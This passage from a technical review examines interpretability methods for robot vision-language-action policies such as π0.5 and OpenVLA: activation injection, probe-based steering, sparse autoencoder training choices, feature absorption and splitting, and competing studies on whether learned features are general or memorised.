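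If the scene and the target together explain 90 percent of a component's variation, and the scene alone explains 70 percent and the target alone 30 percent, then 60 percent is unique to the scene and 20 percent is unique to the target. After training, the share unique to the scene rose and the share unique to the target fell in all 12 components from layer 2 onwards. A probe could still decode the name of the requested object, but the name accounted for less of the variation. This is consistent with the policy's behaviour but doesn't explain it, because a small part of an activation can still control the movement.

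### Replaying the activations of another task

Grant and colleagues used a more drastic method, activation injection, to find out what the layers near a policy's output contain. It works as follows:

1. Run the policy on task A until it succeeds, saving the activations of the chosen layers at every step.
2. Start task B in its own scene.
3. At each step of task B, overwrite the activations in those layers with the ones saved at the same step of task A.
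4. Let the policy finish its computation and carry out the action, then repeat with the new camera images.

If the saved activations represented an abstract goal such as "pick up the cup", the policy might look for a cup in the new scene. If they represented a path to a fixed place, the arm would repeat the path from task A. To measure which happened, Grant and colleagues compared each action with the actions from ordinary runs of both tasks:

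difference = similarity to task A's action − similarity to task B's action

Similarity here is the cosine between two actions, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and −1 when they point in opposite directions. A difference above 0.05 counted as an override, and differences between −0.05 and 0.05 were left out as ties.

On π0.5, the override rate was 99.6 percent over 1,968 rollouts, and task B succeeded in only 2.6 percent of them. A random vector of the same size gave an override rate of 45.5 percent, close to the 50 percent expected by chance, so the content of the saved activations matters. The override rate was 52.1 percent on SmolVLA and 57.0 percent on GR00T N1.5, an earlier version of GR00T N1.7.

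The lower rates are hard to interpret. SmolVLA's 52.1 percent averages 78.6 percent for injection into its action expert and 25.6 percent for its vision-language model. SmolVLA's code structure also meant that the injection replaced only part of what each layer passes on. GR00T N1.5's rate fell to 6.7 percent when the researchers compared the gripper's velocity instead of the action and included ties. The differences between policies may therefore come from the method as much as from how the policies represent goals.

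The high rate on π0.5 has a simpler explanation than a stored goal. Grant and colleagues overwrote layers 16 and 17 of the action expert, the last two of its 18 layers, at every action position. Only a fixed readout follows, so the new scene can hardly influence the movement. π0.5 produces a movement by starting from random numbers and refining them in ten steps. With the last layers overwritten, the result is

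movement = task A's movement + (new random numbers − task A's random numbers)

Grant and colleagues derive this and confirmed in simulation that using the same random numbers reproduces task A's movement exactly. On π0.5, injection therefore comes close to replaying a recorded movement. This shows that these layers contain a nearly finished movement, so an overseer might learn little from a probe there that they couldn't learn from the movement command itself.

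A narrower swap was inconclusive. Grant and colleagues replaced only 20 of the 1,024 numbers in layer 17, choosing those that best distinguished the goals. The policy still completed task B in every rollout for three of five pairs of tasks, and in 67 percent of rollouts for a fourth. This could mean that the decodable goal information in this layer doesn't control the arm. But replacing 15 numbers associated with the direction of movement had equally little effect, so both swaps may have been too small to matter.

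### Are goals stored as positions?

Grant and colleagues repeated the experiment on a UR10e, an industrial robot arm, after training π0.5 on seven tabletop tasks. One task was to put a soft toy in a bowl, and another was to stack two blocks. When they injected the activations for stacking during the toy task, the arm switched to the blocks in 26 of 26 rollouts. When they injected the activations for the toy task during stacking, the arm completed the switch in 18 of 26 rollouts, and in the other eight it reached for the toy but failed to grasp it. The arm never switched without injection, and it switched once in 48 rollouts with random vectors.

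They then moved the object 10 to 15 centimetres from where it had been during the recording. In all 50 rollouts, the injected arm went to the object's old position and usually grasped nothing. When two blocks had been swapped, it stacked them in the wrong order.

Grant and colleagues conclude that the policy ties its movements to absolute positions in the workspace. The injection results are weak evidence for this, because a recorded movement would end at the old position whatever information the policy had used to plan it. Without injection, the same policy reached for the moved object, so in those runs it was using the camera images to find its target.

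Tests that don't change the activations are more convincing. When an object was moved, most of the policies that Zhang and colleagues tested still closed the gripper at its old position. Grant and colleagues changed the object's name in π0.5's instruction and found no significant difference in where the gripper ended up. Both results suggest that some policies rely on learned positions in familiar scenes, though how much seems to depend on the policy and its training. A probe for "heading for the butter" could therefore detect the butter's usual place, just as a probe for "heading for the coin" could detect "heading right".

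### Edits that give the policy a goal

Edits to π0.5's vision-language model give better evidence that the policy uses a goal signal. Grant and colleagues replaced the instruction with meaningless filler of the same length and ran the ten LIBERO-Goal tasks, in which the scene doesn't determine what to do. π0.5 completed the chosen task in 12 of 150 rollouts, compared with 139 of 150 when given the true instruction.

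They then calculated how the true instruction changed the activations at the word positions, averaged this change into a single direction, and added it at layer 2 while the filler stayed in place. π0.5 completed the chosen task in 113 of 150 rollouts, compared with 6 for a random direction of the same size and 2 for another task's direction. So π0.5 can act on a goal signal at the positions of the instruction's words, where Jiang and colleagues decoded the requested object with probes.

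As with Kobayashi and colleagues' subgoals, the best layer for reading the goal differed from the best layer for changing it. Grant and colleagues' classifier was most accurate at layer 13, but edits worked at layers 2 and 5 and had failed at layers 9 and 13 in a pilot experiment. By these later layers, the policy may already have copied the goal to other positions, so the copy left behind has little effect on the movement.

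A single direction doesn't work in every policy. On SmolVLA it failed in all 150 rollouts, but a separate change for each word position succeeded in 26 of 50. Separate changes also succeeded in 93 of 100 rollouts on GR00T N1.5, but in only 8 of 30 on OpenVLA-OFT, barely more than the 6 of 30 with filler alone.

All these edits gave the policy a goal when it had no meaningful instruction to follow. They didn't test whether the same signal could overcome a competing instruction or a strong habit, as it would have to in Jiang and colleagues' scenes.

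### Steering along a probe's own direction

Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, steered π0.5 with the weights of linear probes, which they call observers. The probe's input was the average activation across the vision-language model's positions. If its score fell outside a chosen range, they added the smallest change that would bring it to the nearest edge:

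change = (desired score − current score) × w / (w·w)

Suppose the probe estimates that the arm will lift an object by 0.12 metres and the minimum is 0.20. Adding 0.08 × w / (w·w) to every position raises the estimate to 0.20. This follows from the arithmetic, but we need a rollout to find out whether the arm lifts the object higher.

Buurmeijer and colleagues tested this in closed loop. They ran 100 rollouts per method for the wine bottle task in simulation and 50 for each of the other tasks on a real arm.

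| Desired behaviour | Unsteered | Reworded instruction | Steered along the probe's direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp a wine bottle by its base | 28% | 40% | 73% |
| Grasp a full coffee mug by its handle | 14% | 46% | 74% |
| Choose a banana, not a metal fork, for a blender | 52% | 40% | 100% |
| Choose a glass bowl, not a plastic one, for an oven | 48% | 62% | 100% |

These results show that a direction found by a linear probe can affect which object a robot picks up, so the rest of the network sometimes uses the information that the probe decodes. Bush and colleagues had shown the same for the plans of their Sokoban agent.

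The object choices were easy cases, however, because the unsteered policy was almost evenly split between the two objects, so weak steering might have been enough to determine its choice. In Jiang and colleagues' simulated scenes, by contrast, π0.5 strongly preferred the original object. The mug is a harder case because the unsteered policy grasped it by the rim in 86 percent of rollouts, and steering failed about a quarter of the time.

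Steering also doesn't prove that the policy relies on the direction when nobody is changing it. The added vector might work by disturbing some other process, and the baselines for these rollouts didn't include a random vector of the same size. Another test is to remove the direction and see whether the choice changes. Grant and colleagues removed the directions used by probes that predicted π0.5's next movement almost perfectly, and the rollouts failed. Removing other directions might also have made them fail, so this is only weak evidence that the policy depends on those particular ones.

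The two sets of probes were also trained on different labels. Jiang and colleagues labelled each activation with the object in the instruction, whereas Buurmeijer and colleagues used what the robot went on to do, such as which object it picked up. Only a probe with behavioural labels is trained to predict what the robot will do, but it also needs training rollouts in which the robot doesn't do what was asked. Jiang and colleagues' trials with changed instructions would be a good source of these.

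## How does a sparse autoencoder split one layer into separate features?

Many combinations of features can add up to the same activation. Training pushes a sparse autoencoder to use only a few features for each activation, so how it divides a layer depends on both this pressure towards sparsity and what the policy computes.

### Encoder, decoder and loss

The encoder computes the strength of each feature i from the activation h:

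fᵢ = max(0, vᵢ·h + aᵢ)

Training sets the weights vᵢ and the constant aᵢ, so each feature's part of the encoder is a linear probe with negative scores set to zero.

The decoder adds the features back together:

rebuilt h = c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Here dᵢ is the direction of feature i, and c is a vector that the decoder adds for every input. In the original recipe, which Ahmed and colleagues used on robot policies, training minimises

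loss = |h − rebuilt h|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

over millions of recorded activations. The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty, which charges a price λ for every unit of strength, so a higher λ leaves fewer features on.

Directions usually have a fixed length of 1. Without that rule, training could halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by halving every strength and doubling the length of every direction. Ahmed and colleagues let the lengths vary but multiplied each strength by the length of its direction before computing the penalty, which also prevents this.

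### An example with two coordinates

Suppose a layer has only two numbers per activation, c is zero, and the dictionary has three directions:

| Feature | Direction |
|---|---|
| Red block requested | d₁ = (1, 0) |
| Gripper near object | d₂ = (0, 1) |
| Scene usually paired with red block | d₃ = (0.6, 0.8) |

The activation (1, 0) has only one exact code, 1·d₁, because strengths can't be negative. The activation (1, 1.33) has several, including these two:

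1.67·d₃ = (1, 1.33), with a total strength of 1.67

1·d₁ + 1.33·d₂ = (1, 1.33), with a total strength of 2.33

The L1 penalty favours the first because 1.67 is less than 2.33. A linear probe for "red block requested" with weights w = (1, 0) gives both activations a score of 1, but their codes differ. The first activation turns on the request feature, and the second turns on only the scene feature. An overseer would want to know which of these happened if the policy tends to follow the scene and ignore the instruction.

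But the second code can be wrong. If someone did ask for the red block while the gripper was near an object, the activation could also be (1, 1.33). The dictionary would again give 1.67·d₃, which leaves out the request for the red block. The activation is identical in both cases, so no analysis of this layer alone could tell them apart. Using the penalty means assuming that one cause is more likely than two at once.

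The direction d₃ may not stand for a scene. If requests for the red block often coincided with a nearby gripper in the recordings, training could reduce the penalty by learning one direction for the combination. In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) make the general point that one feature for a combination incurs a smaller penalty than two features for its parts.

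An encoder that produces these codes could use the following formulas, where x and y are the two coordinates:

f₁ = max(0, x − 0.75y)

f₂ = max(0, y − 1.33x)

f₃ = max(0, 1.25x + 1.25y − 1.25)

Unlike the probe, f₁ subtracts part of the second coordinate, so it stays off when the scene feature explains the activation. However, the encoder uses fixed formulas instead of searching for the sparsest code, so on (2, 0), a request twice as strong, f₃ wrongly turns on as well. Encoders can fail in a similar way on new combinations of familiar features.

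### Three ways to enforce sparsity

The L1 penalty also makes features look weaker than they are. Suppose an activation lies along a single direction with true strength s. The loss is then (s − f)² + λf, which is smallest at

f = s − λ/2

With λ = 0.2, the strength of 1.67 in the example shrinks to 1.57. A signal of strength 0.1 or less shrinks to zero, even if it determines which object the robot picks up.

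Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) avoided this shrinkage in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* with a method called TopK, which keeps the k largest encoder outputs for each activation and sets the others to zero. The loss contains no penalty on strength, and researchers choose the number of active features directly instead of adjusting λ to reach it. In tests on GPT-2 small, TopK also gave more accurate reconstructions than the L1 method with the same number of active features.

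The choice of k still affects how the autoencoder divides the layer. With k = 1, the only exact code for (1, 1.33) is 1.67·d₃. With k = 2, the code 1·d₁ + 1.33·d₂ is just as good, because both have zero error and the loss no longer counts total strength. Which of the two the autoencoder produces then depends on what its encoder learned during training.

TopK keeps the same number of features, k, for every activation, although a gripper closing on a bowl in a crowded scene may take more features to represent than a patch of bare table. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) proposes keeping the n × k largest strengths across a batch of n activations, so the number of features can vary from one activation to another. If k is 64, one activation might use 90 features and another 40.

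A running robot produces activations one step at a time, so monitoring can't wait for a batch to compare them with. After training, BatchTopK therefore uses a fixed threshold equal to the smallest feature strength kept in each batch, averaged over many batches. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) used BatchTopK with k = 64 on OpenVLA and π0.5.

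### Dictionary width and dead features

Superposition calls for a dictionary with more directions than the layer has coordinates. But nobody knows how many properties a policy stores, and research teams have chosen very different widths for the same policies:

| Part of the policy | Numbers per activation | Features, Swann and colleagues | Features, Ahmed and colleagues | Features, Jin and colleagues |
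|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 4,096 | 2,048 | 16,384 | 32,768 |
| π0.5, vision-language model | 2,048 | 2,048 | 8,192 | 2,048 |
| π0.5, action expert | 1,024 | 1,024 | 4,096 | 1,024 |

Wide dictionaries can fill up with dead features, which no longer turn on for any input. Once an encoder output is negative on every training example, small changes to its weights don't affect the reconstruction, so ordinary training can't revive it. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90 percent of features died when they did nothing to prevent it. To reduce this, they initialized each feature's encoder weights along its decoder direction and added a loss term that trains dead features to reconstruct what the live ones miss. With these changes, only 7 percent of features were dead in a dictionary of 16 million for GPT-4.

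Jin and colleagues used the same extra loss term, but only about 1,000 of their 32,768 features (3.1 percent) were live at layer 16 of OpenVLA. The reconstruction still explained 99.9 percent of the variation in the activations. In π0.5's vision-language model, where the dictionary was no wider than the layer, nearly all the features were live.

One possible explanation is that a few large components dominated the squared error. Ahmed and colleagues left out two positions in each frame because their vectors were far longer than the rest. On a physical robot running π0.5, they found that an offset shared by all activations made up 88 to 95 percent of each activation's length. A dictionary can reconstruct such components with very few features and achieve a low error while missing most of what changes from one moment to the next.

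Swann and colleagues kept their dictionaries narrow because wider ones had more dead features. But after Ahmed and colleagues subtracted the shared offset, their dictionaries on the physical robot had no dead features at four times the layer's width. The two teams also prepared their training data differently, so width alone may not explain the dead features.

More live features aren't necessarily better. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide dictionary could have a separate feature for every possible activation. It would reconstruct every activation perfectly with only one feature active at a time (k = 1), but we would learn nothing from it about how the layer is organised.

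### Feature splitting

As a dictionary gets wider, one broad feature often splits into several narrow ones, which is called feature splitting. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found one feature for words starting with a capital L and another for words starting with a lowercase l. In a robot policy, a "gripper closing" feature might similarly split into "closing on a bowl" and "closing on a mug". An overseer who finds all the pieces can treat them as a group.

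Split features don't always match a real distinction, though. Shi and colleagues' survey describes a test by Makelov and colleagues, who generated artificial activations from just two clusters in 100 dimensions. Over a wide range of sparsity penalties, a dictionary of 1,000 random directions had a lower loss than the best dictionary of two. Splitting can therefore lower the training loss even when the data contain no finer structure. In GPT-2 small, the same researchers found one yes-or-no property spread over at least ten features, which turned on for small sets of inputs with nothing obvious in common.

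A dictionary that is too narrow tends to merge properties that usually occur together into one feature. Robot recordings make this more likely because the same scene often comes with the same instruction.

### Feature absorption

Absorption is more dangerous for a monitor, because a feature can look reliable and still stay silent in particular cases. It happens when one property implies another. Suppose a policy represents "approaching an object" along one direction and "the object is the butter" along a second direction at right angles to it, each with strength 1. The arm approaches the butter in 5 percent of frames and some other object in 20 percent. With one feature per property, the average total strength is

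0.20 × 1 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.30

Now suppose the butter feature points halfway between the two directions. It can then rebuild both properties by itself with a strength of 1.41, and "approaching an object" can turn off whenever the object is the butter:

0.20 × 1 + 0.05 × 1.41 = 0.27

Both dictionaries reconstruct every frame exactly, but the second has a lower L1 penalty. An overseer who looked at examples of the "approaching an object" feature would see only correct ones, but an alarm that relied on that feature would miss every approach to the butter.

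Chanin and colleagues showed this in a small simulation with four known properties. When the properties occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all four. When one property occurred only together with another, the feature for the broader property stopped turning on whenever both were present.

The researchers then found absorption in every language-model dictionary they tested, several hundred in total. In one dictionary for Gemma-2-2B, a feature that seemed to detect words starting with S stayed off for the word "short", and a separate feature for "short" turned on instead. The "short" feature's direction overlapped with a "starts with S" probe only about a fifth as much as the S feature's did. But it activated about five times as strongly on "short" as the S feature did on other words, so it contributed about as much to the probe's score. When the researchers ablated the "short"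 feature, the model became much worse at identifying the first letter. When they first removed the part of the feature along the probe's direction, ablating it had no significant effect. This feature had therefore taken over the first-letter information that the S feature should have carried.

None of the dictionaries tested matched a linear probe at detecting first letters with a single feature. The tests covered only spelling, so we can't infer from them how often absorption hides a robot's goal. But absorption has a general cause, and goals naturally form hierarchies. For example, heading for the butter implies heading for an object.

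The Matryoshka sparse autoencoder reduces feature absorption by training nested parts of the dictionary to rebuild the activation on their own. The first part must therefore rebuild it without the specialised features that come later. According to Shi and colleagues' survey, this design cut a measure of first-letter absorption in Gemma-2-2B from 0.49 to 0.05, but the dictionary explained two percentage points less of the variation.

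### Itemising a probe's score

Dictionaries and probes can also work together. Let r be the reconstruction error, h − rebuilt h. Putting the decoder's formula into the formula for a linear probe gives

w·h + b = f₁(w·d₁) + f₂(w·d₂) + … + (w·c + b) + w·r

Each feature contributes its strength multiplied by how closely its direction aligns with the probe's. The term in brackets is the same for every input, and w·r is the part of the score that the dictionary doesn't capture. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) used the approximate version, which omits the last two terms, to analyse a truthfulness probe in the language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct.

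In the two-coordinate example, the probe w = (1, 0) agrees with d₁ by 1, with d₂ by 0 and with d₃ by 0.6:

| Activation | Code | From d₁ | From d₂ | From d₃ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1·d₁ | 1 × 1 = 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 1.33) | 1.67·d₃ | 0 | 0 | 1.67 × 0.6 = 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1.33) | 1·d₁ + 1.33·d₂ | 1 × 1 = 1 | 1.33 × 0 = 0 | 0 | 1 |

In the second row, the high score for "red block requested" comes entirely from the scene, which would be a warning to an overseer. In the third row, the same activation is written with its other code, and the score comes entirely from the request. The contributions add up to the right score in both rows, so a correct total is no evidence that the dictionary has divided the score correctly.

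The table also shows why a direction's agreement with the probe isn't enough to identify the source of a score. Of the three directions, d₁ agrees with the probe most, but it contributes nothing in the second row because it is off. Itemising a score also requires each direction's strength on that input.

The same method works for a choice between two objects. If a probe has one set of weights for butter and another for milk, an overseer can subtract the milk weights from the butter weights and break the difference down by feature to see which features counted towards butter over milk.

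The leftover w·r may be large even if the reconstruction is good, because the probe may depend on the part of the activation that the dictionary misses. In Tiwari and colleagues' experiment, the rebuilt activations had an average cosine similarity of 0.89 with the originals and a normalised squared error of 0.21. On Ahmed and colleagues' physical robot, the dictionaries missed 1.5 to 2.1 percent of the variation in π0.5's vision-language model but 31 to 43 percent in its action expert. An itemised score could therefore leave much more unexplained in the action expert than in the vision-language model.

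### One code per position, or one per moment?

A sparse autoencoder usually produces one code for each word or part of a word that a language model processes. A robot policy produces hundreds of activations for every camera frame, and researchers disagree about whether to encode them separately.

Swann and colleagues averaged all the positions in π0.5's vision-language model into one vector per time step. They argue that a time step is the natural unit because it pairs one observation with one action, and that a single image patch means little by itself. They also averaged to save storage, since keeping every position of one layer for 2,000 recorded episodes would have taken about 3.5 terabytes.

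Averaging can make different activations look like evidence for something else, however. Suppose that in the two-coordinate layer, a word of the instruction has the activation (1, 0) and an image patch has (0, 1). Encoded separately, they give "red block requested" at the word and "gripper near object" at the patch. Their average is (0.5, 0.5), which has these two exact codes:

0.5·d₁ + 0.5·d₂, with a total strength of 1

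0.125·d₁ + 0.625·d₃, with a total strength of 0.75

The L1 penalty is lower for the second, so the strongest feature is now "scene usually paired with red block", which was not active at either position. Averaging also weakens any signal that appears at only one position. With 768 image patches and about 21 pieces of text, a signal confined to one word shrinks to less than 1/700 of its strength.

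Ahmed and colleagues encoded every position separately and argue that this is one reason they found many general features where Swann and colleagues found mostly memorised ones. The two studies also differed in width, method of enforcing sparsity and rules for naming features, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of averaging. Swann and colleagues tried encoding words separately, with one averaged vector per camera image, and found the features promising but generally less interpretable. Grant and colleagues found that the choice between averaging and separate encoding can also determine whether a robot still works when the rebuilt activations replace the originals.

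### Separate dictionaries for separate parts

The vision-language model and the action expert in π0.5 need separate dictionaries because the first has activations of 2,048 numbers and the second has activations of 1,024. Jin and colleagues also trained a separate dictionary for each layer and each set of tasks. Feature 128 in one dictionary is unrelated to feature 128 in another, so someone comparing the requested object with the one the arm is approaching may have to find the feature for each in a different dictionary.

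The action expert poses a further problem because π0.5 runs it ten times to refine each movement. Swann and colleagues recorded activations only at the last step. On the physical robot, Ahmed and colleagues used all ten steps and subtracted each step's average, since the activations changed in size and direction between steps. At the last step, 57 to 59 percent of the variation in the expert's activations copied the action it was about to output, so a feature found there, like a probe on the expert's last layers, may mostly describe the movement command.

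### Adding the action to the loss

Reconstruction error gives most weight to whatever varies most, which may not be what matters most to behaviour. Shi and colleagues' survey describes a language-model dictionary that used 593 features for a cluster around one highly variable direction. Disrupting that direction after the first word barely changed the model's output. Another dictionary, trained to preserve both the model's output and its later activations, used two features for the cluster.

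Tan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders*, tried a simpler remedy on an agent that plays the Game of Hidden Rules. The agent puts coloured shapes into four buckets and has to work out the rule from which moves the game accepts. Tan and colleagues added a small linear predictor that takes the features' strengths and estimates the score the agent gives each possible action:

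loss = reconstruction error + L1 penalty + 0.1 × action-prediction error

This encourages the autoencoder to keep a faint signal that affects the agent's choice. The extra labels come from the policy's own outputs, so nobody has to name a goal in advance. But a feature that predicts the agent's next move may do so because the loss rewarded that prediction, which makes it weaker evidence of how the policy organises its activations than a similar feature learned from reconstruction alone.

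## What do sparse features reveal inside trained policies?

Researchers have used sparse autoencoders on robot policies to find features for grasping an object, carrying it and moving the arm in a particular direction. Training produces these features without labels, and researchers' conclusions about a policy depend heavily on how they label them. Swann and colleagues concluded that most features in π0.5 and OpenVLA are memorised, meaning they respond to particular scenes in the training data. Ahmed and colleagues labelled features by a fixed rule, retested the labels on new rollouts, and concluded that both policies contain many general features.

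### General and memorised features

Swann and colleagues ran π0.5 on 1,693 demonstrations from LIBERO and on 2,000 recordings from DROID, a large collection of real robot arms at work in many different places. They ran OpenVLA on 428 demonstrations from LIBERO-Goal. For each feature they computed four statistics:

- **Coverage:** the share of recordings in which the feature turns on at least once.
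- **Onsets:** how many times it turns on, averaged over the recordings where it turns on at all.
- **Run length:** how long it stays on each time, as a share of the recording.
- **Peak strength:** its highest strength in a recording, averaged over the same recordings.

They then labelled 30 features by hand. A general feature turned on in short bursts at the same kind of event, such as a grasp, in many different recordings. A memorised feature stayed on through a few recordings from at most two scenes. They left out ambiguous cases and fitted a logistic regression to the labels. For LIBERO it gives

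score = −4.20 + 1.89 × onsets + 1.80 × coverage + 0.52 × peak strength − 0.36 × run length

probability that the feature is general = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

A positive score therefore means "general". Applied to every live feature in the layers they studied, the classifiers gave these results:

| Policy and data | Live features | General | Memorised |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, LIBERO (40 tasks) | 7,175 | 188 | 97.4% |
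| π0.5, DROID (1,545 tasks) | 6,649 | 719 | 89.2% |
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-Goal (10 tasks) | 9,389 | 42 | 99.6% |

A memorised feature can still be easy to interpret. In a random sample of 120 features, Swann and colleagues matched 95 to a recognisable event or visual state. The general features mostly follow the phases of a task. One LIBERO feature turns on at each grasp and each placement. Another is on while the arm carries an object, and gets stronger as the arm nears the destination. In a DROID recording where the robot moves eight bottles, one feature turns on 16 times, each time as a bottle or the destination plate comes into view.

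### A lasting feature looks memorised

The LIBERO classifier agreed with all 30 hand labels in cross-validation. This is weak evidence of its accuracy, because Swann and colleagues had consulted the same statistics when choosing the labels.

They also describe a LIBERO feature that the classifier clearly mislabels. It turns on once, near the start, in 73 percent of recordings, whatever the scene or task, and probably represents the arm's home position. With only one onset, its score is −1.02 and its probability of being general is 0.27, so the classifier calls it memorised. Even a feature that turns on exactly once in every recording scores only −4.20 + 1.89 + 1.80 = −0.51 before the two smaller terms are added, and those are rarely large enough to raise the score above zero.

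A goal feature might well behave like this. Suppose a feature means "the target is the butter" and stays on from start to finish in one of the 40 LIBERO tasks. If its peak strength is 0.1, the formula gives it a probability of about 0.07, so an overseer who inspected only the general features would miss it.

The classifiers also complicate the comparison between LIBERO and DROID. Swann and colleagues fitted a separate formula to each dataset, and the DROID formula gives more weight to coverage and less to onsets. The DROID formula would give the home-position feature a probability of 0.64, so the same statistics count as memorised in one dataset and general in the other. Part of the gap in the table could therefore come from using different formulas, although more varied training data may well produce more general features.

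Their comparison of training runs on DROID avoids this problem because it uses one formula throughout, but the differences are small. The median probability that a feature is general fell from 0.190 after 10,000 training steps to 0.181 after 90,000. It was 0.206 in a policy trained with knowledge insulation, a method that keeps the vision-language model from degrading while the action expert learns. Swann and colleagues describe this evidence as weak.

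### Names that have to survive a retest

Ahmed and colleagues' system, MIND (Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Diagnosis), instead starts from a fixed list of concepts and then looks for features that match them. State concepts describe the present, such as "bowl grasped". Decision concepts describe the coming action, such as "gripper closing next" or "arm going down next". In simulation, the simulator labels every frame with the concepts that are true in it.

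MIND compares each feature with each concept:

precision = firings while the concept is true / all firings of the feature

recall = firings while the concept is true / all cases where the concept is true

A weak activation may mean less than a strong one, so the rule is applied at four firing thresholds, set at 0, 10, 20 and 30 percent of the feature's maximum strength. A concept qualifies as a name if precision is at least 0.9, recall is at least 0.05 and the feature has fired at least 50 times. If several pairs of concept and threshold qualify, the feature is named after the concept in the pair with the highest recall.

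Suppose a feature fires in 200 cases, and in 186 of them the gripper is about to close. If the gripper is about to close in 1,000 cases overall, the feature's precision is 0.93 and its recall is 0.186. The feature is named "gripper closing next", even though it does not fire in 814 of those 1,000 cases.

The name must then meet the same standard on new rollouts, with the threshold unchanged. The feature must also fire in at least five of these rollouts, and no single rollout may supply more than half of the firings. This prevents a feature that responds to just one rollout from keeping a general name.

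Ahmed and colleagues named OpenVLA's features using nine tasks from a LIBERO suite, each with 12 starting arrangements. They then tested the names on eight new arrangements and on an unused tenth task. On the new arrangements, 15 to 31 decision features and 13 to 28 state features kept their names, depending on the suite. Features of both kinds also kept their names on the tenth task.

The same rule produced no valid names on OpenVLA when applied to individual coordinates of the activations, random directions, neurons or shuffled labels. It also produced none for a dictionary trained on an untrained copy of the policy. The names therefore depend on something OpenVLA learned, and the rule is strict enough that chance matches rarely pass.

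On the other policies, the baselines did better. LingBot-VLA is another VLA policy with a separate action expert, tested here on two RoboTwin tasks. The table gives the number of concepts with at least one valid name on new rollouts, with ranges covering different tasks, training runs or signs of the coordinates:

| Policy and setting | Dictionary | Single coordinates | Random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
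| LingBot-VLA, lifting a pot | 37–39 | 22–29 | 14 |
| LingBot-VLA, pressing a bell | 16–23 | 12–14 | 12 |
| π0.5, four LIBERO tasks | 42–53 | 13–16 | 8–11 |
| π0.5 on a real robot, vision-language model | 14 and 6 | 0 | 0 |
| π0.5 on a real robot, action expert, last refinement step | 5 and 8 | 1 and 2 | 0 |
| π0.5 on a real robot, action expert, first refinement step | 0 | 4 and 4 | 0 |

In an action expert, many directions correlate with the upcoming movement, so even a random one may predict it. The dictionary's advantage on LingBot-VLA is clearer for the robot's state. In the pot task, it captures 9 or 10 state concepts, compared with 4 for single coordinates.

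Feature names also need to stay the same when the dictionary is retrained. Ahmed and colleagues trained two OpenVLA dictionaries from different random starting weights, and the two shared 81 to 83 percent of their named features. Of the shared features, 73 percent had the same name in both, so only about 60 percent of named features reappeared under the same name. An overseer who retrains the dictionary would have to check the names again.

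On the real robot, linear probes could detect every concept on the list from both parts of π0.5, with a median AUROC of at least 0.99, while the dictionary for the vision-language model yielded named features for only 14 concepts in one task and 6 in the other. A high AUROC is a different standard from a precision of 0.9, so the numbers aren't directly comparable. But the probes used the same labels that MIND needs to name features, so an overseer could simply train a probe for a concept already on the list.

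### Why do the two studies disagree?

Ahmed and colleagues blame both the averaging of positions and Swann and colleagues' practice of naming features by inspection. Averaging could hide general features, since Grant and colleagues found that averaging π0.5's action positions removed the distinction between approaching an object, handling it and finishing the task. The criticism of the naming is less convincing, because Swann and colleagues looked for the same pattern in other recordings before labelling a feature general, although they judged it by eye.

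Averaging can't be the whole explanation. In *Beyond Task Success*, Mai, Zhu and Do (2026) also used one vector per time step. They trained a new classifier on the same four statistics and three others, and added a category for features that predict what comes next. It classed 64 percent of π0.5's live features for the current image and 44 percent of its live features for the action as memorised, compared with Swann and colleagues' 97 percent for π0.5 on LIBERO. The two teams also read different layers, but a gap this large suggests that the share of memorised features depends heavily on the classifier.

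The original two studies may not contradict each other, because a large dictionary can contain dozens of features that keep their names on new rollouts even if most of its features are memorised. Swann and colleagues report a share of all features, while Ahmed and colleagues count the ones that pass their test. On OpenVLA, at most 59 of MIND's 16,384 features (0.4 percent) kept a state or decision name at new starting arrangements in any suite. Swann and colleagues also classed 0.4 percent of OpenVLA's live features as general. The similarity is partly a coincidence, because MIND leaves out any general feature whose meaning isn't on its list, and the count of 59 excludes features named for objects in image patches.

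The two papers also use "general" for different ranges of situations. MIND has a separate dictionary for each LIBERO suite, and in two of the three suites used for OpenVLA, all ten tasks take place in the same basic scene. A feature could pass the test on the tenth task and still fail in a different scene. Swann and colleagues looked for features that recur across all 40 LIBERO tasks or the much more varied DROID recordings. Neither paper applies both labelling rules to one dictionary, which would show how much of the disagreement comes from the labels.

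### Game-playing agents

A sparse autoencoder's dictionary of features is easier to check in a smaller agent, because researchers know more about what the agent has to represent. A deep Q-network, for example, plays by estimating the future reward of each available action. *Dead Feature Counts in Sparse Autoencoders Predict Underlying Deep Q Networks' Effectiveness* reports that sparse autoencoders trained on such networks found interpretable features but also had many dead ones. Autoencoders trained on the best-performing networks tended to have a consistent number of dead features. The paper suggests that the number of live features may approximate the number the task needs. But the evidence comes from one simple task, and a similar count doesn't mean that the features have the same meanings.

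Tan and colleagues knew which hidden variable to look for. In their version of the Game of Hidden Rules, each game uses one of two rules, and no shape goes in the same bucket under both. The agent can therefore guess one rule and switch to the other if the game rejects the move.

Some features matched this strategy closely. One was most active when the agent began a game by putting a circle in bucket 1, a move that succeeded about half the time because it is correct under only one of the rules. Another was most active when the agent put a square in bucket 2, which was consistently correct. Tan and colleagues based these descriptions on the 64 decisions where each feature was strongest, so weaker activations might have other meanings.

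They also tested groups of features for the chosen shape and bucket. For each concept, they selected all features with a precision of at least 0.8 and counted a detection if any feature in the group was on. The bucket groups detected every relevant decision, but their combined precision was only 0.51. The shape groups had a recall of 0.79 and a precision of 0.72.

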